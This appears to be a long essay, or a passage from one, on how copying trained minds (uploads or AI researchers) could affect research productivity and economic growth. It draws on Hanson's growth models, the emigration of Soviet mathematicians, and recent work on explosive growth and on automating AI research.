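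Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, objected to the word "harder". Chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The commentary put the number of researchers at 25 times the earlier level, not 18, and found it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million should take more people than going from one to two. Research productivity has fallen in percentage terms, but the density each researcher adds has risen more than a millionfold.

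Both descriptions fit the formula if φ lies between 0 and 1. Past work on chips then helps the next generation of engineers, but not enough for the same number of people to sustain the same percentage growth. If 25 doublings raised the necessary staff 18-fold, each doubling took about 12% more researchers than the one before, and λ/(1 − φ) is about 6. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.83.

In the earlier example of a chip company that suddenly has ten times as many researchers, each doubling took 50% more work than the last, and the burst ended after six doublings. If each doubling takes only 12% more work, the burst lasts for about 20 doublings, by which time chips are a million times as dense. If a doubling used to take two years, these 20 take about 15 years when λ is 1 and 23 years when it is 0.5, compared with 40 years without the copies. The history that Hanson used against Clemmensen therefore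 supports Hanson's own argument for copying, provided the extra researchers were the reason progress stayed steady.

The exponent for chips is 18 times the exponent for the whole economy. Much of the difference must come from what each exponent measures. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make the person using it twice as productive, and many industries hardly depend on chips. Copied researchers could greatly improve things engineers can measure while increasing economic output much less.

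Trammell described another reason why research might add less and less to productivity. James Bessen and a co-author argue that new products increasingly take business from other recent products, and that ideas haven't become harder to find. Trammell gave the example of Amazon, which may be worth billions to its owners even if its customers would be only slightly worse off shopping at Walmart. He wasn't sure that Bessen was right. If Bessen is right, companies that can copy their researchers may use many of the copies to compete with each other, and the public would gain less than one would expect from the number of researchers.

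Such races can also discourage research. Trammell mentioned a family of growth models in which companies invest in a new product only if they expect to sell it without competition for a while. If every company has a thousand times as many researchers, a rival's better version arrives sooner, and the first company has less time to earn back what it spent. Cheaper research partly makes up for this, since the company has less to earn back.

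### A million years of population growth

In 1994 Hanson remarked that knowledge grows faster in larger populations, an idea from Julian Simon's book *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). The economist Michael Kremer tested a similar idea in 1993 against estimates of the human population over the last million years.

For most of that time, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. A tribe that found a way to get more food from its land had more surviving children, until there was no more food per person than before. Population size is therefore a rough measure of how much people knew. According to Trammell, Kremer's estimates imply that whenever the population doubled, the proportional growth rate of technology doubled too. In the research production function, this means λ and φ are both about 1.

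If a population that is twice as large also grows twice as fast, growth accelerates, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Besiroglu uses this to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years and then stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when births could no longer keep pace with output.

The argument depends most on whether φ takes Kremer's value or the modern one. If φ and λ are both 1, a thousandfold increase in researchers would raise growth from 2% a year to 2,000% and keep it there. With the modern figures, growth would fall back to 2% within 17 years.

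Trammell used to think the two results showed that ideas were getting harder to find at an increasing rate, so that progress would eventually stop. He has since changed his mind because he thinks the two periods aren't comparable. Over the long past, Kremer measured how quickly people could produce more of one thing, human bodies. Modern growth consists mainly of new and better kinds of goods, and companies do much of the research for profit, which can slow down for separate reasons. Trammell also called Kremer's data "really sketchy".

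The modern estimate is the better guide to what copies would do, since an uploaded chemist would work on modern problems in a modern company. Kremer's result also has a problem that better data wouldn't fix. Larger populations may have had more ideas, but better ideas also made it possible to feed more people, so population and ideas would have grown together even if extra people contributed little. The extra people were also all different. Farmers in a thousand valleys tried different seeds on different soils, which a thousand copies of one farmer in one valley would have no reason to do.

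### Mathematicians and chemists who changed countries

Copying trained minds is more like a sudden arrival of trained people than a rising birth rate. The collapse of the Soviet Union caused such an arrival, and Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) used it to study how researchers affect one another. The paper quotes the economist Charles Jones, who wrote in 2005 that there was little reason to believe the standard research production function, which Trammell names after him, was correct.

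Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation since the 1920s. In 1936 the authorities accused Nikolai Luzin, a leading mathematician in Moscow, of saving his best results for foreign journals, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian. The Soviet Union and the United States came to specialise in different subjects. Americans published about three times as many papers overall in the 1980s, but the ratio varied by subject. For every American paper, Soviet authors published 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

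After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active. The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. They made up about 1% of the profession, but their share of papers rose to about 12% in the subjects where Soviet mathematics was strongest.

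Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched the subjects Soviet mathematicians studied. They compared how the output of Americans with high and low overlap changed after 1992. Specialists in differential equations encountered many new competitors and ideas, while statisticians encountered hardly any.

The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research did worse. Going from no correlation with Soviet research to a perfect one reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over the 17 years. The average American published 6.8 in that time. Few people came near a perfect correlation. Among the ten most prolific Americans, it ranged from about zero to 0.63. The quarter with the most overlap also wrote roughly 15 to 20% fewer papers that ended up among the most cited. Americans who coauthored papers with an émigré avoided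 this loss but produced no more highly cited papers than before.

The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

The number of paid researchers probably rose very little, however, so that result is only weak evidence against the idea that more researchers produce more knowledge. Universities had a limited number of posts, and federal funding for mathematical research fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. The president of Harvard and the chairman of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help the émigrés settle into American mathematics, and all refused. In the academic year 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs, while unemployment among new American doctors of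 mathematics reached 12%. The study mostly shows what happens when more people compete for the same posts, so it provides little evidence about λ, which concerns the effect of more people doing research.

Cheap copies would loosen the limit on research jobs. If a copy costs $5 an hour and a human researcher $75, the same budget pays for fifteen copies. But Borjas and Doran also describe a limit on attention. A scientist can read only so much, so when better papers arrive, reasonably good ones that would once have been read go unread. Copies can also read papers, but each reads no more than a person does in the same subjective time. If a thousand times as many researchers write a thousand times as many papers, each reads a thousandth of the share of papers that a researcher reads now.

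Young mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, complete overlap between their research and Soviet research tripled the chance that they would stop publishing in any given year. Copies of established researchers would compete in the same way with beginners, from whom employers would have to choose the next minds to copy.

The Soviet émigrés also brought skills that their papers had not conveyed. American societies and publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Americans often didn't read the translations. Once the authors were close by, American citations of pre-1990 Soviet papers rose by 40% compared with the earlier trend. This supports Hanson's emphasis on knowledge that people carry in their heads.

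Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger reported in 2014 that American inventors took out more patents in the specialties of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany than in those of German chemists who stayed behind. Most of the additional patents came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' specialties, and inventors already working there did not become more productive.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, since established researchers didn't gain in either case. Chemistry grew because newcomers could join. A chemical company can hire inventors for a profitable line of work without waiting for a university to create a post. Papers also compete for a limited number of journal pages, while patents don't compete for space. Copies would probably add most in industries that can build more laboratories, and least where a fixed number of institutions and readers decide whose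 work counts.

Studies of researchers who left or died support the same conclusion. According to Borjas and Doran, Waldinger found that doctoral students in Germany did worse after their famous professors left, but the professors' colleagues did not. Another group of economists found that the co-authors of star scientists became much less productive after the star died. An outstanding researcher seems to help students and close collaborators much more than other colleagues. Copies of an uploaded researcher could work in many laboratories at once, so many more people could have her as a teacher or co-author.

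### A hundred chemists who think alike

The émigrés differed from each other and even more from the Americans. Copies of one chemist would start out identical, and Hanson granted in 1994 that this lack of variety would put them at a disadvantage in creative work.

How much it matters that copies think alike depends on the kind of work. Suppose a problem needs an approach that would occur to one chemist in ten. Among a hundred chemists picked at random, at least one will almost certainly think of it. A hundred copies of one chemist will probably all think of it or all miss it, so their chance stays close to one in ten. But once someone has the approach and the laboratory has to test a thousand compounds, a hundred copies are as useful as a hundred different people. They may even be better, because they all handle the instruments the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. Hanson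 claimed in 1996 that most of the expense of research comes from this kind of testing.

Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician whom Borjas and Doran quote, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visitor from the Soviet Union, where mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, and he expected that together they could solve it. Copies of the Americans he had already asked would probably not have helped.

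Hanson thought copies would try to differ from each other. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins who grow up apart, and he expected a member of a million-copy family to try even harder. He gave no source for the claim about twins, and he was mainly discussing values. A copy who wants to stand out can choose another problem or join another laboratory, where experience will change how she thinks over the years, but she can't decide to have an idea that her training and habits of mind don't lead her to.

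People working separately also have the same ideas surprisingly often. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a new radiation belt around the Earth, but Soviet rockets had found it in 1959 and the result had already appeared in English translation. If discoveries tend to come when a field is ready for them, regardless of who works in it, then the similarity of copies is a smaller disadvantage than the example of the hundred chemists implies. But additional researchers would also be less useful, whether or not they were copies.

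Duplication could limit how much a field gains from adding researchers. Suppose a field has 100 problems that are ready to be solved, and any competent researcher can solve one in a year. If 100 researchers each independently pick a problem at random, they solve about 63 of them, because several people choose the same ones. With 1,000 researchers, they solve practically all 100, so ten times as many people make about 1.6 times as many discoveries.

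Copies left to choose their own problems would do much worse than this, since they would all prefer the same one. If a list gave each copy a different problem, 100 copies would solve 100 problems. Human scientists seldom accept such a list, because each wants the credit for the most important result. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. A loyal family could divide a field better than strangers do, which would raise λ, but rival families would still duplicate each other's work.

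An owner can get more variety by copying several people. If one chemist in ten would think of the necessary approach, 22 originals give a 90% chance that at least one of them would, and 44 give a 99% chance. At the $20 billion per scan assumed earlier, 44 originals cost $880 billion. If only one chemist in a thousand would think of it, a 90% chance requires about 2,300 originals.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that if scanning is expensive, or if hardware is already cheap when scanning becomes possible, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Even if three dozen of the originals were chemists, there would be less than a 4% chance that any of them would think of an approach that occurs to only one chemist in a thousand, however many copies each had. Laboratories would then have good reason to keep paying human wages to unscanned chemists.

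## Growth models in which minds can be manufactured

Economists can use the research production function to estimate how many ideas a given number of researchers will produce, but it doesn't determine the number of researchers. If minds can be manufactured, that number depends on how much investors will spend on them. Each new mind raises output, which pays for more minds, but also lowers the wage the next one can earn. A growth model accounts for both effects.

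Hanson built such a model two years after his exchange with Clemmensen. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced it to the Extropians' list as a formal analysis of how "uploads or AIs" would affect growth, wages and population. The growth rates of 4.3% and 45% mentioned earlier come from the later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

### When a machine mind is worth building

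Hanson starts from the production function

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

where *Y* is world product, *A* is the level of general technology and *L* is labour. *M* stands for ordinary computers, which help workers rather than replace them, and *K* for all other capital, including education and training. Each exponent gives the response of output to one input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output.

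Labour comes from people, *H*, and from machine minds, *U*:

*L* = *H* + *U*

Adding machine minds and human workers together assumes that a machine mind can perfectly replace a person in every job. An upload would come closer to this than most artificial intelligences, because it would have all the abilities of the person it came from, but it would still need a good body for physical work.

People can consume output or turn it into capital. One unit of output buys one unit of ordinary capital, and a computer costs *P*, whether it serves as a tool or runs a mind. An investor who buys a computer has to earn interest on the price and also make up for the fall in the computer's value while she owns it. Machine minds therefore become worth building when

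wage ≥ (*I* + *d*) × *P*

where *I* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, *d* is 0.347, or about 35% a year.

Suppose a worker earns $150,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%. A computer that can do her job is worth buying once it costs less than about $378,000. The threshold would be $3 million if the computer's price were constant, but investors wait longer because the price is falling.

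Wages rise while computer prices fall, so the gap between the cost of a machine mind and a human worker's wage shrinks. In Hanson's example, wages grow by 2.8% a year before machine minds appear. A machine mind that at first costs a thousand times too much becomes profitable after about 18 years. If computers never got cheaper, rising wages alone would take about 500 years to make it profitable.

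### Where the 45% comes from

While people do all the work, the steady growth rate in Hanson's model is

*g* = (*t* + α*n* + γ*d*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *t* is the growth rate of general technology and *n* is that of the human population. The top of the fraction adds up the direct contributions of better technology, more people and cheaper computers. The bottom allows for reinvestment, since part of any extra output becomes machines and computers that produce still more.

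Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. The growth rate is then

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3%.

Once investors build machine minds, the supply of labour depends on the price of computers and no longer on births. The human population drops out of the formula, and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

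(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45%.

Splitting each fraction into its parts shows what contributes to growth, in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | People do the work | Machine minds do the work |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Human population | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falling computer prices | 1.4 | 40.7 |
| Total | 4.3 | 45.0 |

General technology improves no faster than before but contributes twice as much to growth, because investors can now reinvest in labour too. Nearly all the remaining growth comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stopped falling on the day machine minds took over, the economy would grow by 4.3% a year, the same as before.

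Hanson fixes both rates of improvement in advance, so the economy in his model grows ten times faster without any speedup in discovery. The model supports his 1994 argument that more workers produce more goods, but does not test his 1996 argument about cheaper research.

The result is also sensitive to the 0.23 at the bottom of the second fraction. This is what remains after subtracting the exponents of labour, capital and computers from 1, and it reflects how much output depends on things that investors can't add to, such as land. Hanson calculated that if all three exponents were 20% higher, with technology adjusted to keep present growth the same, the machine economy would double in less than six months instead of 18 months.

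Trammell and Korinek adapted this part of Hanson's model and set the share of land and other natural resources at 5%. In their version, the growth rate after full automation is the rate of technological progress divided by that share. With progress of 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% before automation, even if computers don't get any cheaper.

If the share of fixed inputs were zero, the economy could grow quickly without any new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, modelled an economy where investors can add both capital and digital workers, and doubling both doubles output. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year and find that it requires

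cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save. They estimate that a computer able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second costs about $15,000, which would be cheap enough if people saved at least a fifth of output.

That estimate is for an artificial intelligence as efficient as the brain itself. An upload that models simple neurons needs about a thousand times as much computing, so it would cost $15 million. If prices halved every two years, it would take 20 years to reach the same threshold. An upload that also models electrical currents would take more than 46 years.

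### More output, less for each mind

After the transition, competition among investors keeps the wage equal to (*I* + *d*) × *P*, so the wage halves whenever *P*, the price of a computer, halves. Because α is 0.25 in Hanson's model, each mind's output is always four times its wage, so output per mind halves too.

Over ten years, the price of a computer falls to 1/32 of what it was. Output rises 90-fold, but the number of minds rises about 2,900-fold.

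The wage exactly covers the cost of the computer. An upload that borrowed money to buy its computer would owe its whole wage to the lender and have nothing left to live on. This would not be a problem for a machine without desires, but the contract lawyer Hanson described in 1994 agreed to be copied only if the copy would find its life worth living.

Suppose every copy insists on keeping $10,000 a year to buy things that don't get cheaper. Once computers cost almost nothing, the wage stops falling at about $10,000. Cheaper computers then help only through their use as tools, and growth slows to

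(0.01 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 7.4%.

The economy takes more than nine years to double instead of 18 months. An electricity bill that didn't fall would have the same effect. The 45% figure therefore requires everything an upload needs to become cheaper as fast as computers do. Virtual houses and virtual food could meet this condition. Hanson also expected the uploads who asked for the least to make the most copies. Still, an artificial intelligence would meet the condition more easily than a copied person would.

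In the simple version of the model, humans earn the same falling wage as machines. Hanson expects people who own capital to work less, because their wages become negligible compared with their investment income.

### The missing benefit of copying

In the last version of his model, Hanson separates hardware from software. Either educated people do a job, or hardware running software does it. A unit of software costs the same as a unit of education or any other capital, and a firm that doubles its hardware must also buy twice as much software to double its output. The model therefore leaves out the saving Hanson stressed in 1996, that a second copy of a trained mind needs no second education.

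The simple version can show roughly what this leaves out. Education is part of *K*, which has an exponent of 0.5. Suppose it accounts for 0.2 of that (an invented figure), and every new mind comes fully trained at no extra cost. The 0.2 then moves from ordinary capital to machine minds, and growth becomes

(0.01 + 0.47 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 75%.

Output doubles in 11 months instead of 18. So free training would raise growth considerably even without additional research, because investors would no longer have to spend part of their money educating each mind. The calculation leaves out what each copy must learn for itself and assumes the original's training never goes out of date.

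### Human jobs, gradual automation and learning by doing

Some customers may always want a human to serve them. If these jobs keep a share of 0.05 out of labour's total of 0.25, growth is 31% a year and the economy doubles every 27 months. Human wages then rise almost as fast as output, since the supply of people is fixed and customers spend a constant share of their income on human service. Uploads would probably leave fewer of these jobs than artificial intelligence would, because a customer who wants to talk to somebody with a human past might accept an upload. A nursery might still require a human.

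In the simple model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also worked out a version in which people have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others. Computers first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then take more as they get cheaper. Their use in some jobs makes human work in the remaining jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall.

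The change can still be quick. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. For computers to go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters, output per person has to rise ninefold relative to the cost of a computer. A threefold rise offsets people's greater advantage, and another threefold rise offsets the fall in wages as people crowd into a third as many jobs. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, this takes about four years.

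This version suits artificial intelligence better than uploads. A program may be excellent at chess and useless at plumbing, but an upload is good at the same things as its original. Once an uploaded accountant costs less than a human one, the same will probably be true of lawyers and managers, if any have been scanned. Uploads may therefore change mental work almost as suddenly as in Hanson's simplest model. Physical jobs would follow once uploads had good enough bodies.

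Hanson let technology respond to the economy in only one variation, based on learning by doing. General technology improves with the total amount the world has ever produced, and computers get cheaper with the total number ever built. He chose the strength of each effect to reproduce ordinary growth of 4.3%. The growth rate is then

*g* = α*n* / (1 − β − 0.23 − γ / 0.11).

The 0.11 comes from assuming that each doubling in the number of computers ever built cuts their price by 46%. Dividing by 0.11 makes computers about nine times as important, because lower prices lead people to buy more computers, which lowers prices further.

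With people doing all the work, the denominator is about 0.09. If machines take over enough work to lower α from 0.25 to 0.241, with γ rising by the same amount, the denominator falls to less than 0.01, and the economy doubles every 13 months instead of every 16 years. At 0.24, when machines have taken over only 4% of human work, the denominator is negative, so no steady growth rate exists and the growth rate rises continually.

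This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the variation. Hanson chose learning effects that would account for all past technological progress, although much of that progress came from paid research. If learning by doing explains only part of the fall in computer prices, machines must do much more than 4% of the work before runaway growth begins. In the rest of the paper, Hanson used fixed rates of improvement so that nobody could attribute his results to a peculiar feature of the model.

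### When output buys researchers

Learning by doing produces knowledge as a by-product. A model can test the 1996 argument only if it includes people or machines that do research, and an economy that can buy more of them.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence could restore the feedback loop between ideas and population, which broke in the late nineteenth century when births stopped rising with output. Machines would take the place of the additional people. Uploads fit the loop more directly, since they would be additional people, or at least work like them.

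Economists call an input accumulable if the economy can turn output into more of it. Davidson's general condition for accelerating growth is increasing returns to the accumulable inputs, meaning that doubling all of them more than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu turn this into a formula. If *b* is the combined exponent of everything that money can buy for production, growth accelerates when

*b* + λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

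The second term is the exponent from the research production function, which is about one third based on recent economic history. With that exponent, doubling research effort eventually multiplies knowledge by the cube root of two, or about 1.26. The table shows the effect of doubling research effort along with every other input the economy can buy.

| What money can buy | *b* | Output from the inputs alone | Output with the added knowledge |
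|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and buildings only | 0.33 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 |
| Minds as well, with Hanson's exponents | 0.77 | × 1.71 | × 2.15 |
| Everything but natural resources (5%) | 0.95 | × 1.93 | × 2.43 |
| Everything | 1 | × 2 | × 2.52 |

In the first row, output less than doubles, so the economy can't keep doubling its inputs, and growth has to slow unless the population rises. In the other rows, output more than doubles, so the next doubling is easier to fund and growth accelerates. Adding researchers to Hanson's model would therefore turn steady growth into accelerating growth, even without learning by doing or a fall in computer prices caused by something outside the model.

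The condition does not specify how quickly growth accelerates. With Hanson's exponents, the growth rate would rise by only about 5%, depending on λ, each time output doubled, so output would have to double about 14 times for the growth rate to double. With *b* equal to 1, the growth rate would rise by around 15% each time, so output would have to double about five times.

Adding copied researchers could also increase knowledge more than adding human ones. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Adjusting for that decline, Ekerdt and Wu estimate the exponent at about three fifths instead of one third. A thousandfold increase in researchers would then eventually multiply knowledge by 63 instead of ten. Trammell and Korinek apply the point to artificial intelligence under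 the heading "Copies of Einstein", but it applies at least as well to uploads, since an owner can copy an able researcher without knowing what makes her able. The similarity of the copies would offset some of the gain.

Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody believes this can happen, and Davidson lists it among the objections to such models. The equations must stop being accurate before that date, but they can still describe earlier years, provided no scarce input runs out first.

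### If machines do only part of the research

Laboratories that still need unscanned chemists can't buy all the research effort they want. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat growth when machines do part of the work, and Trammell and Korinek restate one of their results. If *x* is the share of research effort that money can buy, growth accelerates when

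*x* × λ / (1 − φ) > 1 − *b*.

With Hanson's exponents and the usual estimate of one third, growth accelerates only if *x*, the share of research effort that machines provide, is above 0.69. If unscanned chemists had to provide a third of the effort, growth would not accelerate. If natural resources are the only fixed input in production, with a share of 5%, machines need to provide only 15% of the research effort. Whether growth accelerates depends more on how much of production machines can take over than on whether they can do every part of research.

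In this formula, more machines can partly make up for a shortage of people. If unscanned people provide something that machines can't replace at all, growth depends on those people, however small their share. Aghion and colleagues stress that growth may be limited by what is essential but hard to improve, and use this to explain how firms could automate for two centuries without growth speeding up. In Trammell and Korinek's version, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, so each worker adds more to output, and growth stays steady. Uploads would not follow this pattern, because each one could do all the mental tasks of its original from the first day.

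### If uploads do research and little else

Uploads without good bodies might work in research long before they could build houses. For an economy that automates research but still needs people for production, Trammell and Korinek find a much stricter condition. Since *b* no longer includes labour, more capital adds little to output, and growth accelerates only if

λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

With an exponent of either one third or three fifths, long-run growth would still depend on human population growth. With the lower exponent, automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If population grew by 1.5% a year, technology would improve by 0.75% a year instead of 0.5%.

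Using computers for research could cause a large burst of progress before growth settled down. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia processors that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if each needed 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same processors could run about 10,000 uploads with simple neurons, but only one that models electrical currents. If uploads had to model those currents, the burst would be barely noticeable until computers were far cheaper.

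Computer chips might be an exception to the long-run result. Trammell and Korinek put the exponent for chip research at about 5, close to the figure of 6 derived earlier from a different count. The condition would hold easily if uploaded researchers needed only better chips to multiply.

This is the feedback that Clemmensen described in 1996. Suppose uploads do all chip research, each doubling of chip performance doubles the number of uploads, and the next doubling takes 12% more work. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 56% as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the entire infinite series would take about four and a half years. If λ is 0.5, it would take eight.

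Hanson had asked Clemmensen why the rate of improvement should change when decades of better computers had not changed it. On these assumptions, it would change because the computers would be the researchers. Until now, better chips have helped engineers but have not increased the number of engineers. The calculation also shows that Clemmensen needed to assume that factories would immediately replace old chips with new ones, that experiments would keep pace with thought, and that chip research would not depend on slower progress in other fields. Trammell and Korinek express the same reservation about other fields in their own estimate, since other industries may have contributed to past improvements in chips.

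### Models in which research can't run away

Growth may have stayed steady despite the rising number of researchers because research has a maximum pace, not because ideas have become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek describe a model where technology grows at a rate that rises with the number of researchers but never passes a ceiling, perhaps because experiments have to be done one after another. In this model, uploads would bring the growth rate closer to the ceiling but not past it.

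The estimate of one third doesn't rule this out. It measures only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which could be one third even if both λ and 1 − φ were close to zero. In that case, a thousand times as many researchers would hardly increase the yearly flow of ideas.

Companies' fear that rivals will soon overtake them can also hold growth back. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues give an example where partly automating research lowers the growth rate. Innovation takes two stages and machines speed up only one, so anyone who invests in the other gets a shorter monopoly and has less reason to invest. This seems less likely with uploads, which could work on both stages, but their owners would still need some protection from rivals with equally cheap researchers.

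### Several loops at once

Research in one industry can make research in another more productive, as when better chips speed up software research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include these links in a model with several research sectors, where higher output also pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

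Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated, using a model fitted to trends in artificial intelligence (AI). Growth accelerates without limit and reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over further tasks quickly enough. The six-year estimate depends on present AI trends, so it can't be applied to uploads.

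Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* is a non-technical essay that draws on work by two of the same researchers. It separates three of the loops and gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each would sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips.

Uploads would get less from the software loop. Better software makes an artificial intelligence cheaper to run and more capable, but it would mostly just make an upload cheaper to run, and only until the upload couldn't be simplified further. The two chip loops would work for uploads as they do for artificial intelligence, because better chips, or more of them, can run more minds of either kind. The economic loop might be stronger than in the simulation, because uploads with varied skills could take over far more than 5% of the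 work in other sectors. If so, growth in an economy of uploads would accelerate mainly through factories and investment, and more slowly than in a simulation driven by software.

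## What would stay slow or scarce when minds are cheap

Copied researchers would still need laboratories and electricity, and would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Hanson told Finney in October 1996 that the slowest-falling cost tends to set the pace of growth. He said falling computer costs could set that pace only if computers were the main cost of nearly everything. He thought it remarkable that people had so far reduced almost every kind of cost at a similar rate.

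### When thinking costs a thousandth as much

Hanson's principle applies to inputs that are poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to laboratory time, researchers use about σ% more thinking per laboratory hour. If σ is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is well above 1, extra thinking can replace most experiments.

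The standard production function with a constant σ is

*R* = [*s* × *T*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *s*) × *E*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *R* is the amount of research, *T* is thinking, *E* is laboratory time, and *s* is the share of today's costs that goes on thinking. All three quantities equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, the exponent on *T* is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes plentiful. With laboratory time unchanged, research can then never exceed

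(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Suppose thinking and laboratory time each take half of a research budget, and copying cuts the price of thinking to a thousandth of what it is now. The table shows how much research the same budget would then buy, as a multiple of today's amount.

| σ | If no more laboratory time is for sale | If laboratory time is for sale at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
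| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 | 500 |

If σ is 0.5 and laboratory time can be bought, thinking's share of the budget falls from half to 3%. Making thinking free would raise the multiple only from 3.8 to 4. After that, research gets cheaper only as fast as laboratory time does, as Hanson's principle implies.

Hanson's growth models multiply powers of the inputs together, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. A shortage of one input then can't stop growth completely, because enough of the others can always make up for it. If other inputs were poor substitutes for land, the 45% growth rate in his model would eventually fall to 1% a year, the rate at which general technology improves.

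### Lost scientists and lost buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the two inputs by studying German science departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals or buildings to Allied bombing. Neither loss depended much on how well a department was doing, so Waldinger could treat both as rough experiments.

Waldinger found that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and the loss lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

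These results support Hanson's claim that trained minds are the scarce input. The difference in recovery also fits his reason, since builders can replace a laboratory much faster than a university can replace a generation of physicists. A university with saved copies of its staff could have restored its staff as soon as it had computers to run the copies.

But losing a few scientists is different from gaining many. If the four-to-one ratio means that scientists account for four fifths of research costs in the formula, unlimited thinking in the same buildings would multiply research by five if σ is 0.5, but only by two if it is 0.3. Many sciences also depend far more on expensive equipment now than in the 1930s, so buildings and instruments may matter more today.

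### More ideas than anyone can use

Research also has to reach the rest of the economy before it can raise output. In their 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Finney and colleagues considered whether laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that people had always had many more ideas than they could implement, and that the rate at which they could absorb change had long been one limit on growth.

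If so, cheap research alone would mostly add to the backlog of technologies waiting to be adopted. Copied workers could reduce that backlog, though, because much of the work of adopting a new technology is skilled labour, such as redesigning factories, rewriting software and teaching staff.

Hanson (1998) had made a more formal argument that June in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* He asked what a single new technology would have to do to make consumption per person grow very fast. He imagined ranking all possible investments from best to worst. People fund the best ones first and stop when the return is too low to make them willing to put off consumption. For growth to become very fast, the worst project that people still fund has to pay far more than it does now.

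A technology that greatly improves only some projects may have no effect on growth. Investors who see a very profitable project coming race to be first, starting earlier and earlier until the race has used up the extra profit and the project pays no more than an ordinary investment.

With Hanson's usual assumption about attitudes to risk, his equations give

*A* = (*p* − *n*) / (*i* − *s*)

where *A* is the total return on the worst funded project, including benefits to other people, and *p* is the rate at which people discount the future. Population grows at the rate *n*, investors keep a fraction *i* of the benefits they create, and *s* is the fraction of the world's capital used to make more capital. Total growth is *s* × *A*.

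For 1995, Hanson set *p* at 3%, *n* at 1.4%, *s* at 0.34 and, somewhat arbitrarily, *i* at a half. With these values, the worst project returns 10% and the economy grows by 3.4% a year. Growth of 14% would require an *s* of 0.45 and a return of 32% on the worst project. Computers had not produced anything like this. Hanson explained that cheap hardware was of limited use without professionals who understood both computers and the business they served, and that the cost of training such people fell much more slowly. He expected all new technologies together to bring fast growth in about a century and a half, but thought a single one was unlikely to do so quickly.

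### Finney's question

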